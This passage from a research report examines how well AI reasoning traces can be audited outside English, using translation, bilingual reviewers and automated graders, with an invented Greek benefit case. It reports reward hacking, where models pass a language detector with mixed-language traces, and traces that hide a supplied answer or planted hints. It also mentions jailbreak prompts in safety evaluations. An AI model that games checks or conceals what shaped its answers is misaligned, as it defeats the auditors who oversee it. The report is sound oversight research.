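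Those readers would have found that CAT-Thinking began 84.8% of its traces (643 out of 758) by asking whether it was permitted to solve this type of problem. An auditor who didn't know the model might well report that it checks its authority before acting, or that it suspects someone is testing it. Jinnai's explanation is that traces shorter than ten tokens earned no reward during training, and the question was probably an easy way to reach that length. Training can produce a habit like this in any language, but an auditor needs to have read a lot of a model's traces to recognise one, and few people have read many in Japanese.

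*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared all four methods on the same small models. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on mathematics questions, as average percentages across French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. The last column gives the share of answers that were correct and had at least 90% of their reasoning steps in the right language.

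| Method | Steps in the language | Correct answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 25 | 65 | 0.4 |
| Prefix | 96 | 37 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning | 93 | 39 | 27 |
| Reinforcement learning for correct answers only | 21 | 81 | 1.5 |
| The same, with a language reward for the whole response | 98 | 77 | 74 |
| The same, with a language reward based on each step | 99 | 79 | 77 |

The models in the last three rows had extra training in mathematics, so their accuracy can't be compared with the accuracy obtained using the instruction or the prefix. Among those three rows, reasoning almost entirely in the user's language lowered accuracy by two to four points, much less than the prefix did in Qi and colleagues' harder tests.

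The step-based reward is Wang and colleagues' own method. They first fine-tuned the model on English traces with 30% of the steps translated. During reinforcement learning, they raised the required share of steps in the target language from 10% to 95%. A correct answer earned 1 point and meeting the language requirement added only 0.1, so giving up a correct answer to meet the requirement would lower the total reward. When they rewarded the language fully from the start, the model switched sooner but got fewer answers right.

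### Passing the language test

A developer who rewards a model for using a particular language needs a program to detect that language, and the model learns to pass the program's check. Wang and colleagues saw this when they reproduced M-Thinker, an earlier method that rewards a model when a detector classifies its response as being in the target language, and when a stronger model finds its reasoning similar to good English reasoning. The easiest way to earn both rewards was to keep reasoning partly in English and Chinese while including enough of the target language to pass the detector. One trace that was supposed to be in Thai mixed Thai, Chinese and English words throughout.

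On a harder set of mathematics problems, Wang and colleagues counted an answer only if a minimum share of its steps was in the target language. When the minimum was 80%, M-Thinker and their own model scored about the same, at 38.2% and 37.9%. When they raised it to 95%, M-Thinker's score fell to 22.9%, while their own model's fell only to 34.3%.

Their fine-tuned model failed in a different way. On the mathematics questions in the table, it wrote 99% of its steps in Japanese when it was supposed to, but got only 0.4% of the answers right. Wang and colleagues blamed a similar collapse in the smaller model on endless repetition, which they had noticed fine-tuning could cause. A detector would rate such a repetitive trace as nearly perfect Japanese.

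If the supplier told the Greek authority that a detector classed 98% of traces as Greek, the officials should ask whether it judged whole traces or single sentences. They should also read some traces themselves, because a Greek speaker would spot mixed languages or an endless loop within a minute.

### Whether the answer depends on the trace

Even if the officials get a fluent Greek trace, it could still have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Researchers test this by measuring the model's reliance on the trace, usually by damaging the trace and having the model answer again.

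Zhao and colleagues did this with school mathematics. In one test they removed a third of the trace, from the beginning, the middle or the end. In another they changed a number in the last sentence, so that the reasoning ended in a wrong result. R1-Qwen-32B then gave the changed number as its final answer 12% of the time in English, 46% in French, 57% in Japanese and 60% in Swahili.

The model seems to have relied more on its trace outside English, but some other models did not. R1-Llama-70B repeated the planted number 24% of the time in English but only 7% in Chinese, and the Qwen3 models rarely repeated it in any language, perhaps because the problems were in their training data.

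Repeating a planted error also isn't obviously a good sign. A model that reasons well in English might notice that the last line contradicts the rest and correct it. It would then score low on reliance because it had read the trace carefully. Removing the last third of the trace avoids this problem. In that test, R1-Qwen-32B differed much less between languages, with accuracy falling by 26 points in English, 30 in Japanese and 20 in Swahili.

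Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Reliance Hypothesis* whether reliance depends on a language's resource level, the amount of text available for models to learn from. They gave the same 1,347 multiple-choice questions to four open-weight models in eight languages. Half of the subjects mainly required knowledge, such as medicine and world religions, and half required reasoning, such as algebra and formal logic. Each trace began with a translation of "Let's think step by step".

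They noted the probability that a model gave to its answer, changed the trace and noted the new probability of the same answer. They changed the traces in four ways:

- They kept only the first third.
- They replaced every character with a dot.
- They had another model swap one word for its opposite.
- They had another model paraphrase the first three quarters, and let the original model write the rest.

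Their main measure of reliance is the drop in the logarithm of the probability:

reliance = log(probability before) − log(probability after)

If the probability of an answer falls from 99% to 27%, for example, reliance is about 1.3. If it doesn't change, reliance is 0.

They expressed resource level as a logarithm too, so that one unit means ten times as much text. English has a level of 12.45, or about 2.8 trillion tokens in the collection of web text that they used. Yoruba has a level of 4.63, or about 43,000 tokens. On knowledge questions with one wrong word in the trace, average reliance fell by 0.16 for each tenfold increase in text. The predicted gap between Yoruba and English is therefore:

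0.16 × (12.45 − 4.63) ≈ 1.25

Resck and colleagues give it as 1.3, presumably because they used an unrounded slope. The gap they observed was 1.2.

The averages differ mainly because the wrong word affected more answers in Yoruba, not because every Yoruba answer depended slightly more on its trace. Most answers didn't move in either language. The wrong word lowered the probability of 4% of the answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, and the answers that moved did so by about the same amount in both. Far fewer answers changed to a different option. On world religions, the share that did rose from 2% in English to about 10% in Yoruba.

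Their explanation, the reliance hypothesis, is that a model uses its trace when it can't recall the answer. In English, the fact has often appeared many times in the training data, so the model ignores a slip in the reasoning. In Yoruba, it can recall less and has to follow what it has written. If that is right, resource level should matter much less for questions that can't be answered from memory. On the reasoning questions, the slope for one-word mistakes was close to zero (0.01), as this predicts.

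Resck and colleagues' results suggest that a model's confidence wouldn't help an auditor decide which traces to check more closely. The models did rely more on their traces in languages where they were less confident, with a correlation of −0.97 between the averages. But within any one language, they relied on their traces no more for less confident answers than for others.

### How far these results go

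The pattern for knowledge questions comes from only a few models and languages. All four models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may handle Yoruba well enough to behave as they do in English. None of the eight languages was Greek. Six of the eight have fairly similar resource levels, so the other two, Swahili and Yoruba, largely determine the slope.

The Yoruba data are also the worst. The models produced a usable trace and answer for 97% of the English questions but only 35% of the Yoruba ones, and 31% of those Yoruba answers were right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Two of the models, Aya and Llama, hardly ever produced usable output in Yoruba. Without them, the slope shrinks from −0.16 to −0.06, and the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions is no longer statistically significant. The model that inserted the mistakes was also unreliable,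 changing a single word, as instructed, in only 67% of the English traces and about half of the Bengali and Swahili ones. When Resck and colleagues counted only the correct edits, the slope was −0.10.

The direction of the effect held in all of these checks, so the effect is probably real, but its size is much less certain. Resck and colleagues suggest that monitoring traces may be most informative in languages with little text, where researchers test it least. That may be true, but it would be of limited help to a Yoruba-speaking auditor, because the model usually got the answer wrong even though its trace often shaped that answer.

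The results on reasoning questions are probably more relevant to the housing case. If the prompt contains the eligibility rules, the model has to apply them and can't recall the decision from memory. On reasoning questions, the effect of a one-word mistake varied little with the language. But those questions were mostly mathematical, unlike a benefit decision.

A model can also depend on every line of its trace and still leave out the factor that decided its answer. Resck and colleagues cite work by Onyame and others in which models working in many languages almost never mentioned misleading hints that researchers had planted in the questions.

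Jinnai came across the same behaviour while making training data for a second Japanese model, one meant to use software tools. To get good examples, Jinnai gave the model generating them the correct answer in advance and asked it to respond using its own judgement. It wrote its traces in Japanese, as intended, but they appeared to work out the answer and didn't mention that it had been given. Jinnai knew this was a recognised problem but made use of it, training the new model on about 5,000 of these examples.

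The officials could test whether the Greek traces disclose what influenced the model's decisions. They would submit the same application many times under two surnames and compare the results. If one surname led to more refusals and the traces never mentioned it, they would know that the model's reasoning in Greek, like its letter to the applicant, left out a factor that affected the decision.

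## Translating a reasoning trace

The officials in the housing case have a trace in English, so they need a translation. The applicant wrote in Greek and the model reasoned in English, so the model had already translated what she told it, and it may have made mistakes when it did so.

### The model's own translation

Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, tried to measure how often this first translation causes wrong answers. They collected questions that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, had got wrong while reasoning in English. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then checked each question and trace for mistranslations or omissions of parts of the question. On school mathematics, it classed 77% of the wrong answers in languages with little training text as translation errors, compared with 30% in languages with a lot. On graduate-level science, the figures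 were 44% and 33%.

These are shares of the wrong answers only. Reasoning in English still usually led to more correct answers than reasoning in the language of the question.

In one of their examples, a Hindi problem, Mike has three pen pals left and writes each of them two letters a week. Each letter is five pages long and each page takes six minutes, so he spends three hours a week writing. In English, the model wrote that he sends two letters a week and answered two hours. In Hindi, it multiplied by the three pen pals and got the right answer.

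The example also suggests that 77% is too high. The original English problem says that the friends "each send 2 letters a week". In the Hindi version, the word for "each" goes with the week, so the sentence literally reads "they send 2 letters in each week", and a reader has to guess that it means two letters per person. Some of the information had already been lost when a translation program turned the problem into Hindi, although people checked the result. Saji and colleagues used this original problem set. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2026) used a revised version, whose makers had corrected errors and ambiguities in about 16% of the questions.

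The judge's instructions were also rather leading, since they stated that the answer was wrong and left it to decide only whether translation was to blame. Native speakers of Hindi, Bengali and Malayalam labelled 150 of the same traces, and the judge's labels matched theirs on 77%. So the errors are real and probably more common in smaller languages, but the exact shares are uncertain.

An auditor who knows the original language is in the best position to see such errors. Greek tax forms use the word *filoxenoúmenos*, literally "guest", for someone who lives rent-free in another person's home. Suppose the applicant wrote that she had been a *filoxenoúmeni* (feminine) at her sister's before she started renting. The model noted that she had been "a guest", treated this as a short visit, and looked for the missing document, proof of where she had really lived. An evaluator in Berkeley would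 find nothing wrong with this reasoning, but a Greek official with the application in front of her would spot the mistake at once if she could read the English trace.

If she reads the trace in Greek translation, she may not spot the mistake, because a good translator could easily turn "guest" back into *filoxenoúmeni*, the right word. She needs the English next to the Greek, even if she reads English with difficulty.

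### Why traces are hard to translate

Translators mostly work on finished text, but a trace is more like the rough notes of someone checking a form. An invented passage from the housing case might read, "Surname not Greek, maybe check residence status. Wait, not relevant. Lease? Not attached." A tidy Greek version would be "The applicant did not attach a lease." This is accurate but leaves out everything the officials are looking for. A translator could easily drop the remark about the surname because it is retracted in the next sentence.

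The tidy summaries that Kirouane and Petrocheilos got when they tried to have traces translated may have left out remarks like this. They mention the problem only in passing and don't report how often it happened or how much was lost. It's plausible that the summaries left out such remarks, but somebody should test it.

They also devised a score that would make such a test fairly easy. It measures whether a text shows reasoning as it happens or only justifies a conclusion:

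score = 0.40 × backtracking + 0.25 × checking + 0.25 × continuous prose + 0.10 × length

Backtracking counts most toward the score because a write-up never has it. Greek translations of explanations that people had written for commonsense questions scored 0.27, while traces that a model wrote from scratch for the same questions scored 0.68. An auditor could score a sample of traces before and after translation, and a large drop would suggest that the translator had tidied them up. The auditor would miss a translator who kept every "wait" and "actually" but softened the remarks between them.

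Translation also removes the differences between languages in a mixed trace. If the English trace quotes the application in Greek, the reader can tell the applicant's words from the model's by their language, but not once the whole trace is in Greek. Unexpected changes of language, which Emmons and colleagues thought worth flagging as anomalies, also disappear unless the translator marks them.

Greek grammar also forces the translator to add information. "The applicant" in English could be a man or a woman, but Greek needs either *o aitón* (masculine) or *i aitoúsa* (feminine). A trace with no reference to the applicant's sex will seem to refer to it repeatedly in Greek, which could mislead an official investigating sex discrimination.

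Private shorthand may have no correct translation. Apollo Research found phrases like "disclaim illusion watchers" in the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. English speakers can't say confidently what this means. A translator who turns it into a normal Greek sentence is guessing, and readers of the translation can't tell how odd the original was.

A translation can therefore make more sense than its source. This may partly explain why R1-Qwen-14B usually did better with its Swahili and Telugu traces after Zhao and colleagues put them into English with Google Translate. They assume that the meaning stayed the same and conclude that the model makes better use of English. They may be right, but Google Translate could also have turned some garbled Swahili into sensible English. If a supplier offers test results based on translated traces, the auditor may not learn much from them about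 how the model uses the traces it wrote.

### How good machine translation is

Nobody seems to have published a study in which people compare reasoning traces with their translations. The nearest evidence comes from WMT, an annual competition for machine translation, in which professional translators mark the errors in a translation and usually give it a score from 0 to 100. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, broke down the top scores for each language by type of text. Here are some of them for translation from English:

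| Into | Fiction | Social media | News | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 98.6 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 89.5 |
| Ukrainian | 95.2 | 90.2 | 91.2 | 87.2 |
| Russian | 94.8 | 83.7 | 83.6 | 77.0 |
| Italian | 87.0 | 83.4 | 86.1 | 71.9 |
| Maasai | 17.5 | 10.9 | 8.8 | 8.7 |

Different people scored each language, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The Maasai row is especially doubtful, because the annotators hardly agreed with each other and gave human translations about the same overall score (9.6) as the best machine (9.8). Comparisons within a row are safer. Speech did worst in all five languages, probably because the systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained errors.

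The choice of system matters more in some smaller languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.3 overall for translation into Ukrainian, and Claude 4 scored 85.6. For Icelandic, they scored 77.6 and 47.8, while human translators scored 87.5. Only programs scored the competition's Greek translations, and their rankings were unreliable. They ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first in nearly every language, while human annotators often placed it well behind the leaders.

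The tests have since become harder. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, reports that an older test from the same competition is mostly solved and that the 2026 test is much more difficult. Human translators still came first overall in 2026. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) report in *In the Blind* that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those that came with a video or a screenshot. Their own entry, which combined translations from seven models, scored 87 on software text, 83 on news, 69 on social media and 63 on speech. A trace has the restarts of speech and some of the vocabulary of software, but no transcription errors, so its translation would probably score between those for speech and software text.

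An automatic quality score can mislead an auditor who can't read the source, because it may rate a translation highly even when it is in the wrong language. Kanojia and colleagues used three scoring programs to rate every translation of 3,277 documents, and chose the best for each. A language detector flagged 154 of the chosen translations, mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian where there should have been Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. (Nine were false alarms, Indonesian misidentified as Malay.) Of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 54 were in another language. Preferring translations that resembled those of other systems reduced the total only to 87, because several systems had made the same mistake.

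A Greek official would notice if her translation arrived in Russian, but not if it contained an ordinary mistranslation in good Greek. The scores wouldn't help her either. On text-only documents, scores from the program the team relied on most had a correlation of just 0.07 with human scores.

Better instructions may help more. When Kanojia and colleagues had GPT-5.5 correct their chosen translations, it rewrote over 99% of the documents and lost some of the details they were tracking. After they told it to change only confirmed errors, its corrected versions kept more of those details than the translations it started from. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) found that telling a model who the readers are and what tone to use made its translations of speech and social media suit those readers much better, but barely improved its translations of news. Traces are informal too, so it seems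 worth telling the translator that the reader is an investigator who needs every hesitation and aside, although a translation that suits its readers can still be wrong.

### Summaries in the user's language

With a closed model, the officials may get only the developer's summary of the trace. OpenAI has offered such summaries in languages other than English since at least February 2025. Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3 mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model reviews the raw trace, removes unsafe content and simplifies complex ideas, and that the same step gives non-English users the reasoning "in their native language".

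Developers who build on OpenAI's models may not get this. In *Reasoning summaries should be send in the language of the user*, an undated post on OpenAI's forum, one developer complains that all the summaries arrive in English even when the user and the model both write in French. The ministry's supplier would be in the same position.

With Claude, the supplier might not receive a summary. According to Anthropic's documentation, a setting controls whether developers get one, and on many models it is left out by default. Neither company seems to publish a list of the languages its summaries come in, or any measure of their accuracy in each.

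Even a summary in perfect Greek would be hard to use as evidence, because OpenAI's process translates, simplifies and censors in one step. If the surname is missing, the officials can't tell which of the three removed it.

### Counting what goes missing

Suppose the authority obtains 10,000 raw traces from the ministry's system, and 20 of them contain a telling passage, such as a remark about a surname. A reviewer who reads English catches 80% of these, which is 16. If translation blurs 10% of the passages beyond recognition, 18 are left, and a Greek reviewer who is just as careful finds about 14:

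20 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 14.4

The authority would still have a strong case with 14, but if the translator tidied away half the passages, the reviewer would find only 8.

Translation can also add telling passages that weren't in the original. If this happened in one trace in a thousand, the reviewer would have about ten false alarms. She can resolve those by having someone check the English, but nothing prompts her to check for passages that were lost in translation.

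The authority could estimate the losses by having a bilingual person compare a random sample of passages with their translations. If 1% of passages had an omission, the chance of finding none in *n* passages would be 0.99 to the power *n*. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the authority needs that chance to be at most 5%:

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.99) ≈ 298.1

To show that fewer than 1% of passages contain an omission, the checker has to go through about 300 passages without finding one. If she finds one omission, she needs about 470 passages in total to support the same claim. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, she needs about 3,000 passages without an omission. Checking 300 short passages takes perhaps a few days, which most authorities can manage.

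Even if the checker finds no errors, she has probably not seen any of the passages that matter. If each trace has 50 passages, there are 500,000 in all, and a random sample of 300 has only about a 1% chance of including even one of the 20 important ones. She will have learned that the translator handles arithmetic and eligibility rules well, but the translator could be much worse at asides about surnames. The checker could test this by writing a few hundred such remarks into copies of the English traces and counting how many survive translation.

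The calculation also assumes that errors are random, but translation programs tend to repeat the same mistake. Suppose the model always writes "flag the name" when it treats a surname as suspicious, and the program always translates this into the Greek for "note the name", which sounds like clerical routine. One wrong word can hide the point of a text, as when a German abstract of 1869 translated Mendeleev's "periodic" as "stepwise". If errors were random and occurred at a rate of 10%, the officials would lose about two of the 20 passages and still see the pattern in the rest. The repeated mistranslation of "flag" makes them lose all 20, even though it affects only 0.004% of all passages and would almost certainly pass the check.

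More readers of the same translation wouldn't find the error, and running the translation program again would probably produce the same words. A second program might do better, unless it makes the same error. The surest way to find the error is for a bilingual checker to search the English traces for every phrase that refers to a name and check how each one was translated into Greek.

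## How human reviewers and automated graders perform outside English

The officials in the housing case might decide to read the English trace themselves. It is only a few pages long, and many Greek civil servants know some English. But people read more slowly in a second language and miss things they would notice in their own. The evidence on the size of these effects comes from scientists, aircraft maintenance staff and trainee teachers, who all read tidier texts than a reasoning trace.

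### Reading English as a second language

Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023), in *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, asked 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities how many minutes they had needed to understand the last English article they had read in their field. Among scientists who had published only one paper in English, those from Bolivia, Spain and Ukraine, where average English proficiency is moderate, needed 47% more time than native speakers. Those from Bangladesh, Japan and Nepal, where it is lower, needed 91% more. The scientists estimated these times themselves. The non-native speakers don't seem to be slow readers in general, because they gave shorter times for reading the same article in their own language than the native speakers gave for reading theirs in English.

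A native speaker who reads a trace in five minutes would need about 83 hours to read 1,000. At the survey's rates, a reader with moderate English would need 122 hours and a reader with weak English 159. The real difference may be larger, because scientists mostly read edited prose about subjects they know, whereas a trace contains abandoned ideas and private shorthand.

An authority can at least budget for extra time. Drury and Ma (2005), in *Language error in aviation maintenance*, studied 254 maintenance staff at nine sites in Chinese-speaking countries, where English is the language of the job. In a test with work documents, the staff kept their accuracy about the same and took as long as they needed. A Chinese translation was the only aid that made a significant difference, and it made them about 10% faster. (The wider project, for the US aviation regulator, also tried simplified English,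 a glossary and an English-speaking coach.)

The gain is small compared with the scientists' figures, perhaps because maintenance staff use the same kinds of document every day. A mechanic who misreads an instruction may also find out quickly, when the part doesn't fit, whereas an official who overlooks a remark about a surname gets no such warning.

An experiment in Spain comes closer to an auditor's work because it tested whether readers noticed a problem that nobody had told them to look for. Calvo Valiente, Gómez López and colleagues (2024), in *Readers' Behavior during a Monitoring Task in English as a Foreign Language*, gave each of 169 trainee teachers an English science text of about 150 words and asked them to write down anything that made it hard to understand. Every text contained a contradiction. The one on the greenhouse effect said early on that the Earth would be extremely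 cold without it. After five more sentences, it said that the greenhouse effect must disappear completely to make the planet more habitable.

Only 42% of the students reported the contradiction. The share was 12.5% among beginners, 20% at elementary level and 60% at intermediate level, but only 61% among upper-intermediate and advanced students. Nobody in this last group reported an unknown word, so those who missed the contradiction probably didn't miss it for lack of vocabulary. One student who missed it complained that a sentence had "made me doubt what I was understanding", but decided that the sentence was just in the wrong place.

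The software showed one sentence at a time and recorded the order in which students opened them. All 71 students who reported the contradiction had gone more or less directly from one of the conflicting sentences to the other, but only 7 of the other 98 had. Calvo Valiente and colleagues conclude that most of those who missed it never compared the two sentences. Some students may have noticed the contradiction first and then gone back to check it. Still, the result suggests that reading a trace once from start to finish is a poor way to audit it.

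The experiment did not include a comparison with reading in Spanish. Gómez and Sanjosé López (2012) made that comparison in *Effectiveness of comprehension monitoring strategies in EFL of nonbilingual Spanish university students*. Calvo Valiente and colleagues report that, overall, the students in that study detected 78.3% of the planted inconsistencies in Spanish and 33.3% in English. The 2012 paper found that the gap narrowed as students' English improved.

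Suppose again that the ministry's traces contain 20 telling passages, and that a reviewer would catch 80% of them in her own language. If her detection rate fell by the same proportion in English, she would find about seven:

20 × 0.8 × (33.3 / 78.3) ≈ 6.8

If a Greek translation obscured a tenth of the passages, she would find about 14. Someone with her level of English would do better with the original only if the translation obscured more than half of the passages. An official with excellent English might well do better with the original, so the authority should test its staff's English before it decides which version to use.

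The calculation may be too pessimistic, because a reader can spot a remark about a surname by reading a single sentence. It probably applies better to errors that require comparing distant passages, as when the model writes on the first page that the lease is attached and on the third that it is missing. But 80% may be too high even for someone reading her own language. *Validation of illustrated texts* cites an experiment by Singer and colleagues in which people had to judge the consistency of every sentence in a short story and still missed nearly half of the inconsistent ones.

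### Raw traces and summaries

Reading raw traces is hard work even in English-only tests. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, recruited 100 people online and showed each of them five questions about which events had overlapped in time, with the model's answers. One group of 25 also got the raw traces from DeepSeek-R1. Another 25 got summaries of those traces, which a small OpenAI model had written under instructions to use fewer than 100 words. (The other two groups read explanations written after the fact, or reasoning steps from a conventional program.) These are some of the ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5:

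| | Raw traces | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 |
| No major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 |

The ratings for missing steps should worry auditors. People who read short summaries of long traces were more confident that nothing important was missing than people who read the raw traces, even though a short summary has to leave steps out. The summary readers had nothing to compare the summaries with. A Greek official with only the developer's summary would be in the same position, and a fluent summary could easily reassure her.

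Bhambri and colleagues measured how the traces felt to read, but didn't ask anyone to find an error. Someone who finds raw traces exhausting might still catch the remark about the surname in the first few traces, but is unlikely to read the thousandth as carefully.

### Does a grader give the same verdict in every language?

No authority will have people read all 10,000 traces from the ministry's system, so automated graders will do most of the reading. A reliable grader should give a text the same verdict in English and in Greek. Counting matching verdicts is a start, but a grader that accepts nearly everything will produce many matches by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, corrects for this, with each language treated as a rater.

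Suppose a grader checks five answers, each in four languages:

| Answer | English | Greek | Hindi | Thai | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | correct | correct | correct | 6 of 6 |
| B | correct | correct | correct | correct | 6 of 6 |
| C | correct | correct | correct | wrong | 3 of 6 |
| D | correct | correct | wrong | wrong | 2 of 6 |
| E | correct | wrong | wrong | wrong | 3 of 6 |

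Four languages make six pairs, so there are 30 pairs in all, and 20 of them match. The observed agreement is 20/30, or about 0.67. The grader gave the verdict "correct" 14 times out of 20 and "wrong" 6 times. If it had handed out verdicts at random in those proportions, two of them would match with a probability of:

chance agreement = 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

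kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.67 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.21

A kappa of 1 means the grader gave each item the same verdict in every language, and a kappa of 0 means its verdicts matched across languages no more often than chance would predict.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, ran this test on five models, using reading comprehension, mathematics, translation, summary and dialogue tasks. The material covered 25 languages in total, though no single task covered them all. They report an average kappa of about 0.3, but the scores in their main table average 0.24 for correct-or-incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. In separate comparisons with English, the graders were usually more consistent in European languages such as German and Spanish than in languages with less training text, such as Telugu.

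These averages are hard to interpret, alarming as they look, because Fu and Liu gave the graders only reference answers already known to be correct. They did this to make sure the texts matched across languages. A perfect grader would therefore have accepted every answer. When nearly all verdicts are the same, chance agreement is very high, and a few errors can bring kappa close to zero.

Their figures contain enough information to recover the raw agreement. Since every answer was correct, a grader's accuracy is also the share of its verdicts that were "correct", which gives the chance agreement. The last column below follows from the other two:

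| Grader and task | Accuracy | Kappa | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading comprehension | 98% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 66% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama-3.3, reading comprehension | 79% | 0.07 | 69% |

GPT-4o has by far the best kappa of the three, but GPT-3.5's verdicts matched much more often. That doesn't make GPT-3.5 the better grader, because it may accept almost anything, and a test without wrong answers can't reveal that. An auditor mainly needs to know how often a grader misses a bad text in Greek that it would catch in English, and neither kappa nor accuracy measures this here. Llama-3.3 clearly did have a problem, since it rejected about a fifth of the correct answers and often rejected an answer in one language but accepted it in another.

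The five models are also old. GPT-4o's kappas were typically about twice GPT-3.5's, so current models may well be more consistent. However, Fu and Liu found that neither a larger model nor extra multilingual training directly improved consistency. They got better results from an ensemble, which pools several verdicts.

Few researchers seem to have studied how automated graders perform outside English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched the main archive of research on language processing as of November 2025. Of 650 papers that mentioned automated graders, only 33 used them across languages or in languages with little available text, and the review lists only one of the 33 as pooling verdicts from several graders. The review found inconsistent results and a tendency to trust the graders too much. It also notes that automated grading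 is most tempting in languages with few human experts, where graders are often least reliable. One research team avoided automated graders altogether for that reason.

### Checking a grader against native speakers

Someone who knows the language has to check a grader's verdicts to find out whether they are correct, rather than just consistent. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how public AI institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom did this in ten languages in early 2025. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts from English into the nine other languages, partly by machine, and had native speakers check the translations. The prompts concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks, which are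 attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

Two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered the prompts. A third model graded each response as acceptable or not, and also noted whether it was a refusal. Human reviewers then did the same. This is how often the grader and the humans disagreed, to the nearest percent:

| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 19% |
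| Telugu | 15% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 11% |
| Farsi | 9% |
| French | 8% |
| Korean | 7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

Vij and colleagues call the grader a useful baseline that still needs human oversight. That seems rather kind to it, at least in Japanese. On average across the languages, human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. A program that accepted everything without reading it would therefore have disagreed with them about 21% of the time, hardly more than the grader did in Japanese. (The comparison is rough, because Japanese reviewers may have accepted more or fewer responses than average.)

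The grader and human reviewers disagreed most often about responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content anyway. The grader often accepted these. One user gave a man's name and address, said they had a lock of his hair, and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model listed what the sample would need and suggested asking a professional. The grader accepted the response because it was factual and included a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because the tone and amount of detail seemed to endorse the test.

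A trace could also cause the same mistake in the opposite direction. In the invented trace from the housing case, the model follows its remark about the surname with "Wait, not relevant." A grader that gives too much weight to disclaimers might pass the trace because of those three words.

The grader agreed with the Kiswahili reviewers much more often than with the Japanese reviewers, even though models have far more Japanese text to learn from. The amount of text available in each language therefore doesn't explain the ranking. Politeness may be part of the explanation, because indirect refusals are probably harder to classify. According to Vij and colleagues, the models tended to avoid direct refusals in Farsi, French, Japanese and Korean, where they would seem impolite, and all four languages had disagreement above 5%.

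The mix of prompts also differed. Outside English, jailbreaks caused the most disagreement wherever the institutes tested them, but the Cantonese set had no jailbreaks, so its low disagreement figure isn't comparable. The reviewers may have differed too, and perhaps the Japanese reviewers were stricter. Most languages had only a few reviewers, and some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

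A grader can also know the language well but get the law wrong. The Canadian institute, which reviewed the Cantonese responses, found that the grader did not account for regional context. The prompts had the same problem. One was meant to test whether a model would help violate the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016. A grader for the housing case would need to know Greek benefit rules as well as the language.

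A disagreement rate below 5% would not be enough for the officials either, because a grader could miss all 20 telling passages in the ministry's 10,000 traces and add only 0.2 percentage points to its disagreement with human readers. As with translation, the authority would have to plant such passages in test traces and count how many the grader flags.

### Grading the records of agents

The exercise in ten languages covered only final responses. A later exercise, in July 2025, came closer to covering reasoning traces. The institutes gave AI agents 158 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). The agents could use simulated tools, such as a file reader, and had to reason before each use. The graders saw the full record, including that reasoning.

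This time the two graders were a large closed model and a smaller open-weight one whose developer lists only English as a supported language. Human reviewers again marked each record as a pass or a fail. For example, an agent given a malicious task passed only if it refused outright, and one given a harmless task failed if it refused.

This exercise probably understates how much the human reviewers and the graders disagreed. If a grader decided that an agent had completed a fraud and the human decided it had got only halfway, both verdicts counted as fails and therefore as agreement. The institutes also left out records that the human reviewers could not assess. The reviewers could see the graders' verdicts while deciding on their own, which probably drew some of them towards the same answer. An authority that wants to know how good its grader is should hide the verdicts until the human reviewers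 have finished.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kiswahili had been among the four languages with the least disagreement in the earlier exercise. Both the graders and the tasks had changed since then, so it is hard to say why the Kiswahili results were so much worse. But a supplier who has tested a grader on short Greek answers can't assume that it will be reliable on long Greek traces.

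### Who ran the tests

Adan and colleagues studied who controlled these exercises. They distinguish between authority over design (what to test and how to score it) and authority over infrastructure (computers, data, money and access to models). They then reviewed the published record of every institute's role in three joint exercises, the two above and a pilot in November 2024.

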